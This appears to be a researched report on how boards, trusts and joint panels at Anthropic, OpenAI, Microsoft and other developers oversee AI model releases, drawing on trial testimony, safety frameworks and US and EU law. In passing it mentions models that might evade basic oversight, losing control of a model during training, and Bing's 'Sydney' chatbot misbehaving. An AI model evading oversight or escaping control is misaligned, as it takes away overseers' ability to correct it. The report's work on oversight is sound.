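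2. They agree on an objection and take it to the chief executive. This might take a day if they are all reachable, or a week if they want an expert's opinion. Advising the company's leadership is part of their job, and a chief executive who knows that they elect most of his board may decide to wait.
3. If he refuses, they ask the directors to meet. A board can meet by telephone within a day, though two weeks is more realistic for busy people who want to read the evidence first.
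4. The board votes. The trustees cannot tell the directors they elected how to vote, because directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, not to the trust. If all seven seats are filled and all four Class T directors agree with the trustees, they win by four votes to three.
5. If one of the four sides with management, the launch wins by the same margin, and the trust has to replace that director. Removal could be quick, since the trust holds the only share that votes on it. But removal alone leaves a tie, so the trustees also need a successor. The last vacancy remained open for more than four months. The trustees could surely move faster in an emergency, especially if they had a candidate ready, but they would be asking someone to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies in order to overrule its chief executive within days.
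6. The new majority orders the company to hold Heron back or withdraw it. Engineers can switch off a model in minutes. If the chief executive refuses to give the instruction, the board can replace him, which might take another week.

With a week's warning and four willing directors, the trust could stop Heron about two days after hearing of it. The process would take 21 weeks if the trustees needed one week, the directors two, the search for a successor 17 and the final order one more. By then, Heron would have been on sale for nearly five months and done most of the harm the trustees feared. If Anthropic had published the weights, the trust could have stopped Heron only before launch day.

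While this went on, the founders could campaign among the employees to overrule the trust. The trustees would know this, which gives them a reason to save their power for a case in which the staff would take their side.

### A backstop

The obvious criticism is that none of this is a check on a particular launch. The executives can approve and release a model before the trustees hear of it, and the trustees' only firm remedy is to change the board. OpenAI's arrangement looks better on this point because its Safety and Security Committee can order the company to halt a release without first removing anyone.

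Anthropic in effect describes the trust as a backstop. The trustees are meant to choose sensible directors, the directors to choose and supervise a sensible chief executive, and the trustees to step in only if that fails. Anthropic has described the trust's role as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership, which does not include reviewing launches. When Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but the trust's stated purpose was to help the company balance commercial success and public good "over the long term".

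This arrangement has some merit. A chief executive makes far more decisions than a panel of outsiders could review, and a body that can change the majority of a board has a little influence over all of them. The trustees are also more detached than OpenAI's committee, most of whose members probably sit on the board of the company they oversee. Anthropic's trustees do not share responsibility for the product plan, and no one at the company can dismiss them for being difficult.

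As a backstop, the Trust offers good protection against a gradual decline in standards. If Anthropic released three models in a row with weak safeguards, the trustees would have time to read the reports, commission a review and replace a director who had stopped asking questions. They could also complain in public, since they write the closing commentary in the company's yearly Public Benefit Report, first published this year (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust offers poor protection against a single irreversible mistake, such as losing control of a model during training, because the trustees would need to know of the risk beforehand and the current policy gives them only briefings at intervals that Anthropic chooses.

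The trust's position could strengthen over time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that the founders' Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days, but the trust's Class T share has no expiry date. The founders would then lose their guaranteed majority of the general vote, while the trustees would still elect four of the seven directors.

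## Did the Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board bind anyone?

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was a joint panel that Microsoft and OpenAI set up to review OpenAI's models before release. It probably constrained OpenAI at least once, because a senior executive insisted on a review, but it did not stop Microsoft from testing an early version of GPT-4 on the public. The DSB was not a board of directors and had no general legal power over either company. It had to restrain two companies, one a major investor in the other, whereas OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees each oversee a single developer.

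Much of the evidence about the Deployment Safety Board comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, so his lawyers chose witnesses who made OpenAI look careless. But those witnesses spoke under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could question them. Other details come from insiders who talked to journalists. This evidence is weaker because nobody cross-examined the insiders.

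### What the panel was supposed to do

Microsoft (2023) described the panel in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a statement dated 26 October 2023 that it prepared for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had established the DSB's processes in 2021, when no law required anything of the kind. For a model such as GPT-4, the procedure went roughly like this:

1. OpenAI developed the model on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers.
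2. If the model crossed a capability threshold that the companies had agreed on, it went to the DSB before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment means building a model into a product, such as a search engine.
3. Staff prepared a file for the panel on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. It covered deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave and, where appropriate, tests by outsiders.
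4. The panel reviewed the model, including what it was capable of.
5. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of any product of its own that contained the model.

The panel's remit therefore began at release. In the passage on the DSB, Microsoft mentioned no power over training or the companies' internal use of a model.

Microsoft also wrote only of "review" in that passage, not approval. Others have described the panel's approval as required. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, complained in a letter to Altman that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Insiders also spoke of features the panel had "approved". Both companies probably treated its approval as necessary, but Microsoft did not explain in that passage what would happen if the panel refused or had not finished its review.

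Microsoft's account of the panel also names no members and gives no voting rule. The rule for settling disagreements between the companies would have mattered most. Each company could block the other's releases if both had to consent, but if each could clear its own products, the panel was mainly a place to exchange test results.

It is also unclear whether the companies had written the panel into a contract. Microsoft called it a set of "processes" that it expected "to evolve over time", which sounds more like a working arrangement than a contract. If so, a company that ignored the panel would have broken an understanding with its partner, but the partner would have had no obvious legal claim.

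### The test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated the model. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, described this under oath, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

The New Yorker had published more details on 7 April 2026, a month before her testimony. Its reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, used internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam Online's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they reported that Bing users did not know they were trying GPT-4, that OpenAI had advised against the test, and that Microsoft went ahead without the panel's clearance.

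Signs of the test had been public since February 2023, when Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India 4 months ago* reported that Microsoft had been publicly testing a chatbot called "Sidney" the previous November. The chatbot already had problems like those that embarrassed the company at Bing Chat's launch. This was probably the same test, though the article was about the chatbot's odd behaviour, not the missing review.

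According to Warren and Trahan, Microsoft first denied that the test had happened, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. The reversal makes it fairly certain that the test took place, because Microsoft had every reason to keep denying a false story. In its October 2023 statement, Microsoft had told the UK government that the DSB's review process had covered GPT-4. It did not mention in that passage that members of the public had used the model first.

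The panel's rule covers downstream deployment as well as "release", so Microsoft would have had a weak argument if it had claimed that the rule did not yet apply to a test. Suppose the owner of a search engine with 100 million users (an invented figure) switches on Heron for 1% of them as a small experiment. A million people are then using the model before the panel has finished its review.

OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by accident. According to the New Yorker investigation, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, an employee pulled aside Tasha McCauley, then a director, as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

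These are recollections given to reporters, and they do not establish exactly what Altman knew when he briefed the directors. If OpenAI advised against the test, someone there knew about it beforehand, but not necessarily Altman. Windows Central later wrote that OpenAI's lead counsel had rejected the allegations in a report about Altman's dismissal. That report covered the India test, but it is hard to tell whether he was disputing the test, Altman's silence about it or something else in the report.

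### Three changes to GPT-4

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that at around the same time, in the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to the same account, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who relied on insiders.

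Toner made a broader version of this complaint on a May 2024 podcast covered by Fortune (2024). She said that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. She was not under oath, and she did not identify the three enhancements in that remark.

The jury later watched her sworn deposition on video. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who reported live from the trial for The Verge, wrote that she said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time and that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Their reports of her deposition do not mention the three enhancements. Her testimony makes Hagey's account more believable, but the count of one approval out of three still rests on what insiders told a journalist.

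That count doesn't show whether the panel rejected the other two changes, which would suggest that it was willing to say no, or had not yet considered them. Altman's mistake may also have been innocent, since a busy executive could confuse changes that staff had submitted with changes that the panel had approved.

The effect on the directors would have been the same either way. They had the legal power to hold back all three changes, because the nonprofit's board then governed the whole company. But directors who believe a specialist panel has already approved something have little reason to review it themselves. The DSB's existence may therefore have slightly weakened their oversight by making an incorrect assurance sound authoritative.

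### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

The best evidence that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) constrained OpenAI comes from a dispute about a later model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dispute, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether he was telling the truth, she replied, "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

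Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through "the board", by which she meant the DSB and not the directors.

Peters does not name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a revised version of GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, included the same dispute in a 52-page memo he sent to the independent directors in 2023, and lawyers who later questioned him about it called it "the Turbo matter".

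Sutskever testified in October 2025 that Murati gave him this information and that he believed it, so the memo does not independently support her story. The screenshots in that part of the memo also came from her, and he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He added that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters. OpenAI's lawyer drew out these admissions, presumably to show the jury how little he had checked.

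The one first-hand witness could compare only what Kwon and Altman told her. Kwon might have given Altman an ambiguous answer that Altman took as a yes. It was reasonable to ask a lawyer, because the panel had already reviewed GPT-4 and somebody had to decide whether a revised version crossed a threshold again. Microsoft's description of the panel does not specify who makes that decision.

Musk's lawyers told the jury a more damaging version, in which Altman released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. They put it to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they were paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. According to Piedmont Exedra, he answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. His opinion rested on facts he had been asked to assume, and Murati's testimony contradicts the most important of them.

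Her version is more credible on this point because she was there and had no obvious reason to invent a review that makes OpenAI look better. She was criticising its chief executive and now runs a competing company. If she is right, the model did get its review, though Schizer's principle still applies to the false assurance.

Altman took the stand six days after the jury saw Murati's deposition. He rejected Musk's central claim, that OpenAI and Microsoft had in effect tried to "steal a charity", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). His denial concerns the lawsuit as a whole and neither supports nor contradicts Murati's account of the conversation about the DSB.

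The outcome was good, but it depended on a technology chief who doubted what her boss had told her and asked somebody else. If she had been more trusting, the model would probably have skipped review by the DSB. The DSB might never have found out, because it reviewed only what people sent it and had no obvious way to notice what they left out.

### Why the panel could not hold Microsoft back

An approval right restrains a company if it cannot go ahead alone, or if it would lose something by doing so. Neither seems to have been true of Microsoft in 2022.

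Microsoft did not need the DSB's help to deploy GPT-4, because OpenAI was developing its models on Microsoft's computers and Microsoft had its own search engine, engineers and users. OpenAI could in principle have kept the model from Microsoft's product teams until the DSB had voted, but that would have been awkward when Microsoft owned the computers. The DSB also had no managers of its own to instruct, which put it in a weaker position than the board of a joint venture, whose managers answer to both owners.

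No penalty for the India test is publicly known. OpenAI could have complained publicly, delayed giving Microsoft its next model or, if there was a contract, gone to court. Any of these would have meant a fight with the company that supplied its computing power and invested another $10 billion in it in 2023. OpenAI's leaders may therefore have preferred to let the matter drop.

Microsoft seems to have overridden OpenAI's advice a second time when it launched Bing Chat in 2023 despite OpenAI's warning that the service was not ready, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. In the first week, users found that the chatbot went wrong in long conversations, and Microsoft limited them to five messages per chat and 50 per day. OpenAI's warning was advice, and there is no sign that Microsoft bypassed the DSB again. But the launch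 suggests that OpenAI's objections had little influence once Microsoft wanted to launch.

At the trial, Microsoft's lawyers kept asking witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they described. Robertson and colleagues found this increasingly funny. Microsoft was absent from many of OpenAI's internal quarrels, but it deployed the model in the India episode.

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit were the obvious people to respond, but they were badly placed to do so. Microsoft's description of the DSB gives them no part in its procedure and no right to see its decisions, so they had to rely on OpenAI's executives and on employees who happened to speak up. McCauley said in her own video deposition, which Piedmont Exedra also covered, that the nonprofit structure needed the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed. By late 2023, she said, the directors had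 "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner testified, "I was used to the board not being very informed about things."

The directors did not need to know about the panel's routine decisions. But a major investor had just released an unreviewed model against the company's advice, and the directors probably had more reason to know about that than about anything else involving the panel.

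If directors had been fully informed in time, they could have ordered OpenAI to hold back the three enhancements, but they could not have ordered Microsoft to end a test on its own search engine. They could have had OpenAI's executives press Microsoft to stop, or threatened the partnership. They could also have dismissed the chief executive, as they did in November 2023 for a much wider set of reasons.

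### How much did the breach matter?

GPT-4 was not a dangerous model by the standards of 2026, and Campbell, the witness who raised the India test, testified that it did not pose a huge risk. But she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to have processes that people could rely on. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

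Small public tests can make launches safer if somebody acts on the results, since laboratory testing never finds everything. Microsoft listed an incremental release strategy among its safeguards for Bing Chat, on the grounds that problems found in an early preview can be fixed before more people get access. The India test is a weak example of this, because the users had not been told about it and the chatbot's problems, apparent in November, still embarrassed Microsoft in February.

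Mowshowitz argues that the India test did more lasting harm by helping to embed the chatbot's strange personality, known as Sydney, in the text on which developers train later models. This seems to overstate the test's role, because the public launch in February 2023 attracted far more attention and would presumably have filled the internet with stories about Sydney anyway.

Campbell's argument about precedent is stronger, because a review rule is easiest to follow when the model is fairly harmless and little depends on the panel's decision. If Microsoft would not wait for the panel's review of GPT-4, it is hard to see why it would have waited with a more dangerous and much more valuable model. People inside the companies had also seen that skipping the review had no visible consequences.

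The rule did at least give an employee a reason to call the India test a "breach" and raise it with a director. Without an agreed procedure, the test would have been an ordinary business decision that some staff disliked, and the directors might never have heard about it.

### Does the panel still exist?

It is unclear whether the DSB still operates. In October 2023 Microsoft wrote about it in the present tense and said the companies were continuing to refine it. The GPT-4 Turbo review that Murati described dates from about the same time. Witnesses in 2026 discussed the panel's past conduct, but their reported testimony does not show whether it has met since.

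OpenAI has since built other procedures. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework gives Microsoft no part in launch decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can now halt a release. These changes make the joint Deployment Safety Board less necessary to OpenAI, but they don't prove that it no longer exists, because a company's safety policy need not list its agreements with partners.

If the DSB still exists, it may still have the weaknesses it had in 2022. Neither company has publicly identified a penalty for launching without the DSB's approval, and there is no public sign that its decisions go directly to OpenAI's directors. Until one of the companies confirms that the DSB still reviews models, it would be unwise to count it as a safeguard on current models.

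## Do other developers or the law give boards a say over releases?

Boards have less say over releases at the other large American developers than at OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon leave the decision on a risky model to executives or internal review bodies, and their safety frameworks give the board a general role or none. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has published rules on when a risk is acceptable but doesn't name who decides. The law does little to change this. A European code and the Delaware courts call for oversight, and California and New York require a published process, but none of them requires directors to vote on a model.

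### Who approves a risky model?

Microsoft now develops its own advanced models as well as using OpenAI's. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with an OpenAI document, grades a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. If the grade is high or critical, safeguards must reduce the risk to medium or below before release. Staff then send a recommendation to the "Executive Officers" in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme. These officers or their delegates "make the final decision", and Microsoft does not limit how far down the company they can delegate it.

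Microsoft's framework is subject to "board oversight" as part of the company's ordinary corporate governance, which gives the board no power beyond what every board already has. Nobody has to show the directors a model's documentation before launch. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, but it does not say who would order or end the pause. The framework does not mention the Deployment Safety Board, the panel Microsoft once shared with OpenAI.

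Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives an unnamed body the right to approve some releases. A model that has reached a dangerous capability level can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Small private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, can skip the full capability assessment if the same function accepts the risk.

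The function is probably Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). That description does not mention directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Some directors sit with senior managers on the AGI Futures Council, which gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on artificial general intelligence. The council may well influence policy, but advising on the long-term effects of AI is different from deciding whether to release a particular model.

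Google DeepMind also requires the same approval before staff use a model for high-risk work if the model could greatly speed up AI research or might be able to evade basic oversight. For models that criminals could misuse, it requires approval only for external deployment. If Google had built Heron and the model had reached only the cyberattack threshold, the company would need approval before customers used it, but not before its own staff did.

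The online critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the framework's latest version overall but called its governance section "thin". That seems fair, since the section is one paragraph in which the company describes its responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated" without listing them.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is slightly inconsistent about who approves a model. In one passage, "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" can order more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. In another, deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The inconsistency probably matters little because the Chief AI Officer supervises the director. A larger concern is that the same two people assign the model's initial risk level, which determines the security it needs, and then judge whether the model meets that requirement.

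Meta (2026) announced this version of its policy on 8 April, saying it "strengthens how we make deployment decisions". The policy has a strong rule for small public tests. Meta will run a preliminary assessment before trying a model on a limited share of users if the model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than its predecessors. A similar rule would have covered Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. But Meta's board has only general oversight of "product and regulatory compliance" and no stated role in approving a model.

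The governance section of Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* does not mention the board. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the evaluation team reports to the senior vice president in charge of developing it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leadership must approve the safeguards before deployment, and reviews a second report on how well they work "as part of a go/no-go decision". The senior vice president presumably wants to launch the model. The security chief and the lawyers provide some balance, but they are also employees.

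xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, makes an evaluation of the risks a precondition for public release. The company will proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The rules on making that judgment do not name a person or committee. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose filing for a stock market listing set out Grok's legal risks, as Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, reported. The directors with the most general power over Grok therefore also oversee a rocket business.

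A reasonable argument for leaving boards out of these clauses is that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft sell thousands of products, and their directors cannot study each one. Anthropic does little except build and sell models, so it is more practical for its directors to read a report on one.

The case is weakest for publishing a model's weights, which a company cannot undo. Meta's framework applies the same approval clause to such an "open release" as to other deployments, so on the looser reading of that clause the Director of Alignment and Risk could authorise one alone. Google DeepMind also allows for publishing weights, and may accept weaker security for a model if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks.

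Companies also differ in who must agree when they argue that competitors' models already pose the same danger. Google DeepMind may consider rival models with weaker safeguards when judging how much risk its own release would add. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models with published weights. At both companies, the usual internal decision-maker judges the argument. Anthropic requires its board and its trustees to approve a Risk Report when such a comparison is a major reason for going ahead. This right is narrow, but the five other developers have not published an equivalent.

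### The European code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to prescribing a role for boards. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance another way.

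The safety chapter deals with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under its eighth commitment, a signatory must allocate four responsibilities:

- Oversight of how the company manages these risks. This can go to a committee of "the management body in its supervisory function", which at an American company roughly means directors acting as supervisors rather than managers. It can also go to another suitable independent body, such as a council.
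- Ownership of the risks, which belongs to the executives who run activities such as research and product development.
- Support and monitoring, which belongs to an executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer.
- Assurance, meaning checks by internal auditors or outsiders on whether the arrangements work.

The code therefore requires a signatory to arrange oversight, which a board committee can provide, but it does not require the board to decide on releases. Under another commitment, a company may proceed with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, but the directors do not have to make that finding themselves. xAI's framework uses nearly identical wording. A company could comply with the code even if its chief executive approved every release and a board committee only read reports a few times a year.

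OpenAI gives the directors of its Irish subsidiary "systemic risk oversight", a term taken from the first of these responsibilities. Their role is therefore probably to supervise the process rather than to stop launches.

Some boards may have a larger role than the public documents show. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a full framework but can publish only a summary, and OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as such a summary for EU purposes. Microsoft or Google could have assigned oversight to a board committee in an unpublished version, though the AI Office should know if they did. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

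### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier model developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out these processes.

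The Act requires a company to have a process but lets it choose who decides, so a framework under which the chief executive decides alone is lawful. A company can also rewrite its framework without a board vote, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. After six months, for example, xAI replaced its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), in which it had declared compliance with the Act.

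SB 53's whistleblower protections give directors one right: to be notified of employees' reports. A large developer must give employees who work on serious safety risks a way to report dangers and violations anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. Management cannot remove this right by editing a policy.

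The California rule could make a real difference at Meta, which plans to send every internal report of non-compliance to its governance staff and to the two executives who approve models. If an engineer reported that those executives had approved a model improperly, the report would go to the executives themselves. Under the California rule it would also go to the directors, though it could take three months to reach them if it was made just after a quarterly update.

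A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The maximum penalty for one violation equals about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover, and about ten minutes for a company with a hundred times the revenue. The fine alone would hardly deter a company from launching a valuable model early.

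Still, the penalty gives promises in the framework legal force. If a company wrote that its board must approve every dangerous model, releasing one without a board vote could break state law. The Act therefore gives lawyers a mild reason to leave the board out of the framework.

California may not be able to enforce the best-known descriptions of the board's rights at OpenAI and Anthropic, because they are in documents separate from the companies' SB 53 frameworks. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, but the board's right to reverse a launch is in the older Preparedness Framework. The newer document refers readers to the older one for "additional detail" on deployment. The attorney general could argue that this reference brings the board's right under SB 53, and OpenAI could argue that it only points to a voluntary policy. Anthropic's compliance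 framework for SB 53 is also separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and the amended law follows California's approach instead. Large developers must publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Microsoft already revised its framework in February 2026, partly to reflect it.

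Like SB 53, the amended RAISE Act only requires a company to have a process. The earlier version's prohibition would not have given the board a vote either, but it would have let a director who opposed a launch tell the chief executive that the release was illegal. Under the amended law, the director has to argue that the release is unwise, unless it also breaks the company's own framework.

### The duty to pay attention

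Delaware's courts impose a duty of oversight on directors themselves, named after *In re Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referrals. Directors breach the duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting and controlling the company's central legal risks, or if they have such a system but knowingly ignore serious warnings. A plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just poor judgment.

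For years, plaintiffs almost never won these cases, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, get past the first stage. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and alarming test results reached managers but not directors. The company had followed many food safety rules, but the court said this did not show that the board had tried to monitor the matter most important to the business.

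A similar claim against Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes survived a motion to dismiss in 2021 and settled for $237.5 million. Severe harm from a frontier model could plausibly lead to the same kind of claim, and directors of an AI company who had never asked for safety reports would be in a similar position to Blue Bell's.

The Caremark duty requires directors to oversee the company, but they do not have to approve a launch, or even hear about each one, provided that they have a reliable way to learn of serious problems. Directors who do nothing about a warning may be liable. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's directors would find it hard to claim they did not know the dangers of cybersecurity testing.

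The duty has two large limits. Courts act after the harm, with any damages normally going to the company rather than the people hurt, and they have been much readier to enforce the duty over breaches of law than over ordinary business risks. Releasing a dangerous model was once mostly a business risk, but SB 53 partly changes that. A company that ignores its own framework may now be breaking the law, and Delaware directors may not knowingly let a company break the law for profit. Boards could therefore take the Act's small fines more seriously than their size suggests.

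Not every developer's directors are subject to this duty, because a company's internal affairs generally follow the law of the state where it is incorporated. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and SpaceX in Texas. Judges in those states may find Delaware's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Amazon and Microsoft are not among them. Minimum standards for the six companies' internal controls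 are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord's reported terms give boards no role. Companies voluntarily commit to having a safety team and an auditor, so the accord is another rule about process. The safety teams will presumably work for management.

Who the auditors report to may matter more. At companies listed on American stock exchanges, a committee of independent directors must appoint and oversee the financial auditor. If the January standards copied that rule, directors would have a source of safety information that did not go through the chief executive first. If the auditors report only to management, directors may get another summary from management instead.

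### Seven developers compared

The table shows the board's rights under each company's published rules and, for OpenAI, the commitments from its 2025 restructuring. Every board also has its general power under company law.

| Developer | Final decision-maker | Board's right | When it applies | Who can amend the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate governance function", probably the Launch Review forum | None over a particular model; some Alphabet directors sit on an advisory council | The council advises on long-term questions | Not named; "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates |
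| Meta | Chief AI Officer, or possibly the Director of Alignment and Risk | General oversight of compliance | At no fixed point in a release | The Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updates |
| Microsoft | Executive Officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | General oversight | At no fixed point in a release | Not named; the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates first |
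| Amazon | Senior leadership | None stated | – | Not named |
| xAI | Not named in the rules on accepting risk | None stated in those rules | – | Not named in the passages on periodic review |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | Reversal by the board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt releases and has an "effective approval right" of uncertain meaning | Reversal at any time, with no guaranteed notice; the committee's rights cover releases and perhaps training | Chief executive for the Preparedness Framework; the Foundation and the for-profit company together for the committee's contract |
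| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Usually notification; approval, jointly with the trustees, of some Risk Reports | Notification after the decision; approval when comparison with other developers plays a major role | The board, after consulting the trustees |

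## Has a board ever delayed, reversed or blocked a model?

Yes, but the only known cases are delays. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had held up other models. There is no public record of OpenAI's board reversing a launch decision, or of Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) delaying, blocking or objecting to a model. The other large American developers give their directors no specific right over individual models.

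### What counts as a use?

Companies often postpone models, sometimes for safety reasons, and their directors often know about it. That doesn't mean the directors made the decision. The evidence about any one case falls into one of four grades:

- A recorded act. The body itself voted, gave an order or made a formal request, and a document or a witness with direct knowledge confirms it.
- A delay caused by questions. The body asked for more information, and the launch slipped while staff collected it.
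- A management decision that the body knew about. Executives decided, and the directors had a chance to object.
- No public record. The body may have done nothing, or it may have acted in private.

OpenAI's management decided to release o1 in September 2024, and the directors knew about the decision. OpenAI said that month that the SSC and the board had reviewed o1's safety assessment, but it did not say whether they had asked for changes or whether the launch would have waited if they had been slow to respond.

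### Two formal requests

OpenAI called Kolter as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Kolter had been on OpenAI's board since August 2024, according to *Live updates*, local television station KTVU's running account of the trial.

Not For Private Gain, which quotes the court transcript, gives the fullest public account of Kolter's testimony on delays. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on "many other" occasions it had asked for information or more data "prior to final review", which also ended up delaying the model. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto and Field, 2026), also gave the number of requested delays as two.

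This is good evidence that the requests happened. Kolter was under oath, was describing his own committee's work, and could be questioned by Musk's lawyers. Not For Private Gain is a critic of the restructuring and had no reason to make the committee look stronger than it is. Kolter had a reason to present the committee as active, since he was appearing for the defence, and he told the jury the same day that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. But inventing two formal requests would have been reckless, because real ones would presumably have left emails or minutes.

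The verdict does not help to assess his evidence, because neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether OpenAI's safety oversight worked. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding.

The word "requested" does not make clear which right the committee used. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the SSC had the authority to delay a release. Kolter may have been using a polite word for an order, as directors often do. Or the committee may have asked for more time and the executives agreed, though they were free to refuse.

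He also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. That is encouraging, but it means nobody has found out what happens when the chief executive refuses. How much the lack of pushback shows also depends on what the committee asked for. A chief executive would be unlikely to resist three extra days for a minor model, but might resist three extra months for a flagship.

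### What Kolter's evidence leaves out

The public accounts of his testimony do not name the two models or give the date, reason or length of either delay, so it is hard to tell how much difference the committee made.

The dates of the two requests would show which rights the committee had at the time. OpenAI set up the SSC in May 2024, so both requests came within the two years before Kolter testified. About 17 of those 24 months fell before the October 2025 restructuring. If both requests came before the restructuring, nobody has yet publicly confirmed a formal use of the SSC's powers under the agreements with the attorneys general.

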